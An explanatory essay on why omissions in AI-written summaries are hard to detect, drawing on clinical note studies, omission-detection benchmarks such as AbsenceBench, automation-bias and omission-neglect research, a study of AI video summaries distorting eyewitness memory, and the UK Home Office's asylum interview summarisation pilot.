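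Two studies asked clinicians to rate summaries written by language models and by clinicians. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases and credited those summaries with keeping important information. The older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), used a five-point scale. Physicians' notes scored 4.16 for completeness and 4.90 for correctness, while the model's scored 4.00 and 4.52. Both sets of notes scored lower on completeness than on correctness, but the model trailed the physicians by more on correctness.

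## Why are omissions hard to notice?

A doctor can catch a false statement by looking it up. The summary for the woman with the arthritic knee lists her kidney function as normal, and her doctor can check this against her latest blood test. Five or six such checks would cover the whole summary, but none would lead to the ulcer, because the summary doesn't mention it. To find that omission, the doctor would have to read the record, decide which facts bear on the choice of painkiller, and check whether the summary includes them. That takes longer than working from the record alone, and the summary was supposed to save time.

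Even a short source contains many facts to go through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* listed the core facts of 117 medical consultations and found an average of 25 to 33 per consultation, depending on where the consultations came from. A ten-year record could easily hold a hundred consultations.

Routine questions reveal some omissions. A careful doctor asks about stomach ulcers before prescribing ibuprofen, and searching the record for "ulcer" takes seconds. It is much harder to notice a missing fact that no routine question covers, such as that the daughter who sorts out the patient's pills is abroad until March.

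The speed of the tool also makes careful checking harder. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, argues that such tools produce so many notes that it is hard for doctors to keep checking them properly before signing off. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes".

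### Do doctors miss gaps more often than errors?

The little evidence available doesn't show that doctors catch false statements more often than omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary-care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

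*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The study used only four drafts, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The result would also make sense if most of the physicians skimmed the drafts and sent them. Omissions take more effort to find than factual errors, but only for a physician who is checking, and one who doesn't open the record will miss both.

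### AbsenceBench

Language models can read quickly and without needing breaks, so they seem well suited to the rereading. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find gaps under almost ideal conditions. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software code. The input averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve every task by comparing the two versions line by line.

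Fu and colleagues scored 14 models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole document. A selection of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
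| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The researchers then had three of the models look for inserted lines instead of deleted ones. All three scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and were conspicuous in code, while the deleted lines were ordinary code.

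Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is the cause. For each token, a model computes a "query", which represents what would be useful to know at that point, and compares it with the "key" of each token it can draw on. Tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, and therefore no keys, so the model has nothing to attend to where the line should be.

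To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. Scores rose by a relative 35.7% on average across the two markers and three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, for example, went from 66.9 to 83.3 with the worded marker. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations, because a marker also makes the task easier for reasons unrelated to attention. A person checking a poem would also do better if blanks marked the missing lines. Nobody can mark the gaps in a real summary without already knowing where they are.

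Reasoning raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% on average, and it added about 8,000 tokens of output per task, more than the length of the input. Fu and colleagues think the models may have been writing the document out again to find what was missing. If so, the models, like the doctor, could find the gap only by going back through the source.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least with poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite a long run of missing lines once it finds the start, but scattered single lines keep interrupting it.

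### Models from 2026

These scores come from models that are well out of date, and the AbsenceBench website ranks only those 14. The best newer evidence is *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), which reports the same kind of test on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, using legal contracts, code and school maths problems. The paper plots the scores without listing them, but describes the models as still "far from ceiling" at finding missing lines. All three were near the ceiling at finding lines inserted into code. The inserted lines were written to match each type of document, so the difference between the two tasks doesn't depend on insertions that look out of place.

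Tong and colleagues mainly studied stray spaces inside words, which are common in text from scanned documents. A moderate number of these spaces made the models worse at finding missing lines, but had less effect on their ability to find inserted ones. Omissions may therefore be particularly hard for models to find in a faxed hospital letter. Turning on reasoning helped GPT-5.2 consistently with the contracts, but mostly didn't help Gemini.

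A model can detect omissions much better if it uses code. Wizwand's results page *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists a May 2026 entry in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.1 this way, although it is older than the leading models in the 2025 study. It scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 44.7 on software changes. The entry covers only a validation set, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 scores. Newer models with access to code may well do better.

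But comparing lines doesn't help much in checking a summary. The woman's summary rightly leaves out nearly every line of her record, so a program that listed the missing lines would return almost the whole record, and the checker would still have to find the one missing fact that matters.

### A vague sense that something is missing

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests the harder task of noticing omissions, using notes of medical consultations. The researchers made flawed copies of good notes, removing a fact from 293 of them and adding or altering something in 202. A language model then scored each note against the transcript, using eight set-ups. Counting ties as half, the model scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Random guessing would give 50%.

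Telling the model to look for missing information mostly made it more suspicious of everything. When one set-up asked only whether the note was faithful to the transcript, the model flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the complete ones. Once the researchers also asked about completeness, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. These judges had no reasoning budget. A judge from the Gemini family, which did reason, caught about 20% of the omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, which is better but still misses four in five. (Methods that list the facts first and then check each one do better than an open question.)

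An omission can be hard to notice when the missing fact is mentioned elsewhere in the document. In the original notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers removed a finding from the examination section but left a full mention of it elsewhere, such as in the doctor's conclusions, even the best of the eight set-ups did no better than chance at detecting the omission. A human reader could easily make the same mistake, because a conclusion that cites a finding suggests that somebody recorded it properly.

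*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found something similar with lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word. When two entries were missing, small language models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. The models suggested about 1.1 new entries per list even when the list was complete, so the problem was identifying the missing entries rather than reluctance to add any.

### No agreed list of what belongs

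Even a checker who rereads the source has to judge what the summary should have contained, which depends on the decision at hand. Clinicians disagree measurably about this, and so do language models. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading models graded the importance of the same details, and their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules, agreement between a different pair of models reached 0.66. The rules make the grades more consistent but can't make them right for every decision.

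Comparing the summary with a clinician's may not reveal omissions either, because clinicians' notes have gaps too. The same researchers audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that others use as answer keys. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. The average was 10.7 differences per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts made up 56% of the differences of all grades in the first collection. The audit was strict, since even a good short note leaves out some of what a patient says.

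### What averages and explanations leave out

Suppose two products write summaries that should each contain 25 facts, and both always leave out one. One product leaves out the date of a flu jab and the other leaves out a bleeding ulcer. Both have a recall of 96%, so a buyer who sees only the average can't tell them apart. Weighting the facts by importance, as NOHARM does, solves this only if somebody has already decided which facts are important.

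In *ClosureBench* (2026), a test of whether language models interpret missing records correctly, a good overall score can hide a complete failure. For example, if penicillin isn't on a hospital's allergy list, the patient has no known penicillin allergy when the list is complete, but the answer is unknown when the list is incomplete. The prompt states which rule applies, but many of the questions have the same answer under either rule. A baseline that always interprets absence the same way therefore scores 70% overall, but 0% on the core cases where the rule changes the answer. Several models showed a milder version of this pattern, doing well on the control questions but making mistakes where the rule mattered.

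Explanations also fail to reveal omissions, because they can describe only the information a model used. The hospital model discussed earlier predicts falls using only whether a patient takes sedatives. For a patient who has fallen before but takes no sedative, an explanation would attribute the low score of 3.6% to the absence of sedatives. That describes the model accurately, but it can't include the earlier fall, which puts the true risk at 9%. Summaries that link each sentence to its source have the same limitation. The links help readers catch false statements faster, but a fact that the summary omits has no link.

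An explanation sometimes reveals a gap by showing something odd, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, but many gaps produce no odd result.

### Patients the system never flagged

A false alarm leaves evidence, because a doctor responds to it and finds a healthy patient. When a system fails to flag a sick patient, often nobody checks. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a certain disease. An alert flags 100 patients, and doctors test them all. They also test 45 of the other 900 for other reasons.

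| | Patients | Patients with the disease | Patients tested | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 45 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 145 | 31 |

The hospital's records include all 70 false alarms but only one of the 20 cases the alert missed. The alert therefore appears to have caught 30 of 31 cases (97%), when it actually caught 30 of 50 (60%).

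These records would push the hospital towards more omissions. Suppose it raises the alert's threshold to reduce false alarms, so that the alert flags only 40 patients, 20 of whom are ill. If doctors still test one in twenty of the rest, they will find one or two more cases. The records will show that the share of flagged patients who are ill has risen from 30% to 50%, while the share of cases caught has fallen only from 97% to about 93%. The true share of cases caught has fallen from 60% to 40%.

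Retraining the alert on such data would make this worse. If the hospital counts untested patients as healthy, the 19 missed patients in the table would be labeled healthy, and the new version would learn to give low scores to similar patients.

A hospital would learn about some of the patients an alert system missed when they got worse. But that might happen months later or at another hospital, and somebody would have to connect the illness with an alert that never appeared. The Michigan researchers could count the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed because they looked at every hospital stay in their sample, flagged or not. Employers have even less information, since they never find out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

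Follow-up is also limited for machine-written notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) for omissions and other errors. The physicians had been in the room and could compare a note with what they remembered, but a colleague who reads an unevaluated note a year later has no memory of the visit to check it against.

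### Comparing several descriptions

Blind people who use AI to describe images usually can't check the descriptions against the image. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable parts of descriptions of nine images, including a medicine bottle, a map and several graphs. For each image, participants got either one description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

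| What participants received | Problems reported per image | Rated reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| A digest of the nine | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Part of the increase must occur because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. But participants also relied heavily on comparing descriptions, since inconsistencies prompted about 95% of their reports when they had several.

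Comparing models also exposed omissions. One participant, who often posts photos online, learned from only one of the models that the dragonfly in a picture was out of focus. He thought he would probably have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT.

But participants could notice some gaps without a second description. When they had only one description, 13 of their 24 reports were about a lack of detail. One complained that the description of a medicine left out the dose and ingredients, and another that the description of a graph did not mention the x-axis. They noticed these gaps because they already knew that medicines have doses and graphs have axes. People don't usually expect a description of a dragonfly photo to mention focus, so it took another description to reveal that omission.

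When only one description includes an important fact, comparing descriptions can make that fact look like an error. Participants often took a detail that appeared in only one or two descriptions as a sign of error. One participant flagged a correct mention of Romania on the map because some models had left it out. A doctor with nine summaries of the woman's record might likewise suspect a hallucination if only one mentioned a bleeding ulcer, though the doctor, at least, could search the record to check.

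## How does a missing fact change what people decide?

People who don't notice that a possibility is missing tend to give its share of the probability to the possibilities they can see. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) demonstrated this with a tree diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the named branches, so failures of those kinds now belonged under "other".

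Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people put | Share of the missing failures they moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting, ignition, mischief) | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
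| Students (battery, fuel, engine) | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics (starting, ignition, mischief) | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students attributed most of the missing failures to the remaining branches. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, they put the battery's share at 43% instead of 26%. They did this even though the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything and the tree had a line for other causes. Readers of a machine-written list often get neither a warning nor a line for other causes.

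An error of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose software lists three possible causes of a patient's stomach pain and adds that others are possible. A doctor who orders a further test only if the chance of an unlisted cause is at least 30% would order it at the correct figure of 47%, but not at the students' estimate of 14%.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. So a list that leaves out some of a drug's risks might make the drug look safer overall, as well as making the listed risks look more important.

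Expertise seems to reduce people's insensitivity to missing information but not eliminate it. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The table shows the mechanics doing somewhat better, moving 41% of the missing failures to "other" compared with the students' 16%, although only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found the same pattern, with people who knew more about the subject less biased but still not adjusting fully.

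Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, test three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. The first is availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch doesn't bring any to mind. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a loose wire and finds no ignition branch may count it under the battery. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

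Trusting the tree isn't obviously a mistake. A reader who assumes that a good list includes what matters reasons like the sophisticated reader in Guo and Spiess's model, and will usually be right if the list is good. The assumption is riskier when whoever made the list had a reason to hide something, as in games of strategic disclosure.

### True reports, distorted beliefs

Selective reporting may have similar effects outside the laboratory. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged that accidents and diseases killed about the same number of Americans, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers had printed more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease. Every article could have been accurate. Across 41 causes of death, people's estimates closely followed the number of deaths the papers had reported,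 even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. But Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also print what their readers already find important, so the coverage may not have caused the beliefs.

Consumer researchers call people's insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect", and it could affect how people respond to machine-written summaries of product reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, and 52.3% after reading the original reviews. Dropped complaints could explain much of that gap, but the summaries also changed the tone of the reviews and contained hallucinations, so the figures don't isolate the effect of omission.

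### When no warning appears

A pruned tree still shows some of the possibilities, but when an alert fails to appear, the user sees nothing and has to decide what its absence means. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began studying this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In Skitka's experiment, using a fallible aid made students far more likely to miss events that it failed to announce. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found that professional airline pilots missed such events too, so experience did not remove the problem.

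*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees, who each prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Every case included one drug that was plainly wrong for the patient. The software gave no alerts in three cases, warned about that drug in three, and in the other three failed to warn about it but did warn about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and let them open a standard drug reference at any time.

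Students missed errors in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 77.8% of cases with the faulty ones. That is a rise of 28.7 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms, though the paper describes it as 28.7% more errors. Harder cases made little difference. With the faulty alerts, students failed to notice the wrong drug 79.2% of the time when a case contained six pieces of information and 75.0% when it contained 17. Interrupting them had no clear effect either. The students showed automation bias while doing only one task, although many researchers had thought it arises only when people do several at once.

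The whole 28.7 points cannot be attributed to the missing alert. The faulty software also raised a false alarm in every case, and students withheld the safe drug 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% when they had no alerts. A student who had just dealt with an alert may have felt that the checking was done. The researchers had also reminded students in the cases without alerts that nothing was checking for errors, and advised them to use the reference, which may have made them more careful than usual. An experiment in which the faulty software gave no alerts at all would better isolate the effect of the missing alert.

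The same study is also good evidence for using alerts, since students missed only 8.3% of the wrong drugs when a correct one appeared. If an alert system catches a share q of all prescribing errors, and people behave as these students did, the share that gets through is

missed errors = 8.3% × q + 77.8% × (1 − q)

If q is above about 41%, this is lower than the 49.1% that students missed unaided. With a system that catches 95% of errors, students would still miss 11.8% of them, and a third of those would be errors for which the system gave no alert. So alerts can help a hospital a great deal overall and still make some patients less safe. The calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms. It also assumes that people trust a good system no more than a poor one, which is probably optimistic.

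In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, practising doctors also missed gaps in AI-drafted replies to patients. But the simulation had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how much of the failure came from relying on the drafts.

Giving people the missing information may not be enough to correct their decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which some people followed bad advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. If a hospital puts the full record one click away, the ulcer is easier to find, but a doctor may open the record and still not take in what the ulcer means for the prescription.

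### A collision that the summaries left out

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) reports two separate tests using videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. One measured what AI summaries leave out, and the other measured how a false detail affects people's memories.

The videos were two 25-second animated clips, identical except that one had a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each clip five times, prompted to give a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words. Nineteen of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and on average they left out 51.6% of the central details. They also added things that weren't in the video, such as extra vehicles, so the omissions weren't caused by a lack of space. One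 summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road.

Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that ChatGPT left out 52.1% of central details and Gemini left out 51.1%. But serious inaccuracies appeared in 30% of ChatGPT's summaries and in all of Gemini's. A police force that compared the two only on accuracy would clearly prefer ChatGPT, but would still get summaries that leave out the collision.

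The 19 failures in 20 summaries are closer to one failure repeated 19 times than to a general failure rate, because the summaries covered two nearly identical clips and used one prompt. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) tested a wider range of material, with 120 clips. It rated 37.5% of the summaries high in quality, 34.2% medium and 28.3% low. A low rating meant that the summary lacked key facts or contained hallucinations that drastically changed the meaning. More than one low-quality summary in four is still far too many for evidence in a criminal case.

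For the memory test, 331 people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it, one sentence at a time. The researchers had edited some summaries to name the wrong road sign. Everyone then answered 12 two-option questions from their own memory of the video. Among those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants generally remembered the video, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or by night. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that neither being told an AI had written the summary nor having little trust in AI protected people from the effect.

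This large effect came from a false detail. The experiment compared accurate summaries with misleading ones, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of leaving the sign out. The two percentages also don't prove that the false summaries overwrote anyone's memory. Suppose 28% of people remembered the sign whatever they read, 39% had no memory of it and took the answer from the summary, and 33% guessed. Accurate summaries would then produce 83.5% correct answers and misleading ones 44.5%, almost exactly as observed.

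On those assumptions, 64% of people who read a summary that didn't mention the sign would answer correctly, because 28% would remember it and half of the others would guess right. That is about 20 percentage points lower than with an accurate summary, half the drop caused by the false detail. But if the accurate summary told people nothing they didn't already remember, and the false one overwrote their memories, leaving the sign out would not reduce accuracy. Testing a third group with a summary that didn't mention the sign would show which account is closer to the truth.

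The study also does not show that people forget a collision because a summary leaves it out. Forgetting something so central to what they watched seems unlikely, at least after a day or two. The omission is most dangerous for people who never saw the video, such as a supervisor who reads a summary of body-camera footage to decide whether to investigate an incident. Eiger, in Neuroscience News, worries that police departments may be using such summary tools without rigorous testing.

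### How much evidence people ask for

Advice can also change how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates this from how good the person is at the task. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells real cases from false ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they need before they accept a case as real. Both come from the hit rate (the share of real cases accepted) and the false-alarm rate (the share of false cases accepted):

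d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A person is reluctant to say yes if c is positive and says yes readily if it is negative.

Suppose an analyst with a sensitivity of 1 looks through 200 files, 100 of which belong to a suspect. With a criterion of 0.17, she accepts 63 of the suspect's files and 25 of the others. If her criterion drops to −0.17, she accepts 75 and 37. She gets 138 of the 200 files right both times, so a test of accuracy would show no change, but she now wrongly links 12 more files to the suspect.

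*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured such shifts with 290 people in the UK. Each participant judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that contained misleading cues. One group had no help. The others had different kinds of help based on output from GPT-4, which the researchers had set to be right 70% of the time. Some systems were "recommendation-driven", meaning they gave an answer. One was "hypothesis-driven", meaning it offered ways to explore the evidence and its uncertainty but no answer.

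| Type of help | Change in criterion compared with no help |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All three kinds of recommendation made people more willing to say yes, and the explained recommendation had the largest effect, even though it came with signs of uncertainty. People completed ten practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds without it. From practice to test, the criterion (the threshold for saying yes) fell further among people with a plain or explained recommendation. It did not fall in the group without help or the group with tools only.

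The experiment didn't test omissions, but its result is relevant to them. Someone who needs less evidence will probably stop looking sooner, and so is less likely to find a fact that the system left out. Consistent with this, people with a plain recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. In Benk and Miller's model, people without help have a criterion of about 1.16, which is very cautious, so even the largest shift would leave them on the cautious side of neutral. A lower criterion could be an improvement in a setting such as sepsis, where a miss is more serious than a false alarm, but it would be worrying in a criminal investigation.

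The evidence for the hypothesis-driven design is also weaker than the table may suggest. Its shift differed from that of the plain recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. The difference from the explained recommendation is more convincing. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about this kind of puzzle. Knowing more improved their sensitivity and left their criterion unchanged. This tentatively supports the conclusion, but these participants are not comparable to forensic analysts with 20 years of practice.

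### Good advice that physicians left out

In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, physicians with a strong AI assistant did worse than the assistant alone, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it. In April 2026, 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases from the NOHARM benchmark. For two cases they could use internet searches and reference works but no AI, for two they also had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the plans in the same way as the models' answers.

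Access to AI improved the plans, whether physicians used the chat window provided or chose their own tools. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages. They did so in 222 of the 404 responses for which the study allowed AI, and sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI did considerably better than those who didn't, but they chose when to use it, so part of the difference may come from differences in the physicians or their cases.

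The chat records also show that physicians left out good suggestions from the assistant. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's own advice. The physicians must also have contributed good actions that the assistant hadn't suggested, because otherwise the combined plans couldn't have scored higher than its advice.

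Some of the omissions in the study may reflect judgement or brevity rather than neglect. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which Wu and colleagues think physicians and models may not treat as part of answering a clinical question. The automatic grader was also strict about implied steps, which may have raised the count. The plans were written for cases on a screen, so the study could not measure effects on patients' health.

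Even so, the results suggest that people don't simply defer to machines. Physicians ignored good advice, and some of the students in the prescribing study overrode correct alerts. Both groups could accept or reject what the software showed them, but not what it left out. A doctor who distrusts the summary of the woman with the arthritic knee can confirm that every sentence is true and still prescribe the ibuprofen.

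The form of the task may explain why the physicians filled gaps better than the students did. The students had to spot the bad drug in a list, and the list looked fine when the alert was missing. The physicians had no list and had to think of the actions themselves. If this is the reason, an omission will do the most damage when people start with the software's output and edit it, as doctors do with AI-drafted notes and replies. Neither study tested this. Researchers could test it by giving physicians the same incomplete advice on the same cases, showing it to half of them before they write their own plan and to the other half afterwards.

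## What happened in asylum decisions and at Minab?

Since April 2026, asylum caseworkers in the UK have had machine-written summaries of claimants' interviews. A transcript can be 50 pages or longer, and a claim may depend on a single answer. Suppose a woman mentions once, on page 38, that police came looking for her at her brother's house after she had left the country. If the summary leaves this out, her caseworker will learn about it only by reading the transcript.

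### A pilot with pre-checked summaries

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, calls the tool Asylum Case Summarisation. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a 2026 briefing by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results of a pilot that ran in two eight-week phases in 2024, at two offices that were available to take part. Sixty caseworkers received summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without them in each phase.

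The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less on average with the tool's summaries, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. The evaluation relied on caseworkers' own reports.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office has not published how many of the removed summaries contained false statements, how many omitted information, or what information they omitted. It refused a freedom-of-information request for details of the evaluation, and ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, upheld the refusal.

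The summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved very little time as a result. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This figure probably comes from the same survey, in which case it represents six people.

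Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions from both groups. A similar proportion of each group passed, and the reviewers attributed none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool appeared neither to improve nor to harm the quality of decisions.

That conclusion covers only summaries that specialists had already approved. Caseworkers never used the faulty 9% of summaries, so the pilot could not detect harm from them. The pilot tested the tool combined with a full human check, but the Home Office later rolled out the tool without that check.

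Even without the screening, the pilot was too small to detect a plausible amount of harm. If 90% of decisions normally pass review, and one in five of the faulty summaries had caused an extra decision to fail, the pass rate would have dropped by 1.8 percentage points. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, chance alone could have produced a gap of about seven points between the groups in either direction. The Home Office would need about 4,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-point drop.

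*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, objects to the Home Office's measure of quality. The opinion interprets that measure as a comparison of how many decisions in each group reached the same outcome. This seems to be a misreading, since the Home Office describes quality reviews, not a count of grants and refusals. But the opinion proposes a better measure, which is how often the tool correctly identified the facts that mattered to a claim and how often it missed them.

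The Home Office also looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. Interviews are weak evidence on this point, because a caseworker who overlooked a fact would not know they had missed it.

In the Home Office's defence, its evaluation calls the pilots small-scale and recommends monitoring any rollout continuously and evaluating it fully afterwards. A written answer to Parliament in April 2026, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), added that a Cabinet Office taskforce on evaluation had reviewed and agreed the methods.

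### Saving time and reading everything

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, answered another question in Parliament, this one about how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. His reply, also titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. It did not describe any check of the summaries before use.

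If caseworkers read everything, an omission from the summary should do little damage. In the legal opinion, the barristers doubt that caseworkers can do so and still save time. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript carefully enough to confirm the summary gains nothing from it, so the barristers suspect that caseworkers will rely on the summaries to a material extent. Illingworth (2026) similarly notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes saved were time spent reviewing the transcript.

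The argument is strong but not conclusive. The Home Office describes the tool as a way to become familiar with a case or return to it, and users called the summary a refresher. A caseworker who read the whole transcript last week could use the summary instead of rereading the transcript when she writes the decision, and she would save time without having skipped anything. The pilot could have tested this by recording which pages caseworkers opened, but the Home Office reports only the total time.

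National figures don't yet show any time saving. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's finding that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they don't prove that the tool slowed decisions.

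Staff turnover makes caseworkers less likely to notice omissions. An inspection reported by Electronic Immigration Network found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%. They had typically been in the job for about 11 months. A caseworker needs some experience to recognise that a summary of a certain kind of claim should mention, say, the brother's house.

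Claimants would notice at once if the summary of their interview left something out. But Illingworth points out that they may correct the record of the interview, yet have no access to the summary. The Home Office confirms in a further ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that it gives claimants no details of the tools it uses.

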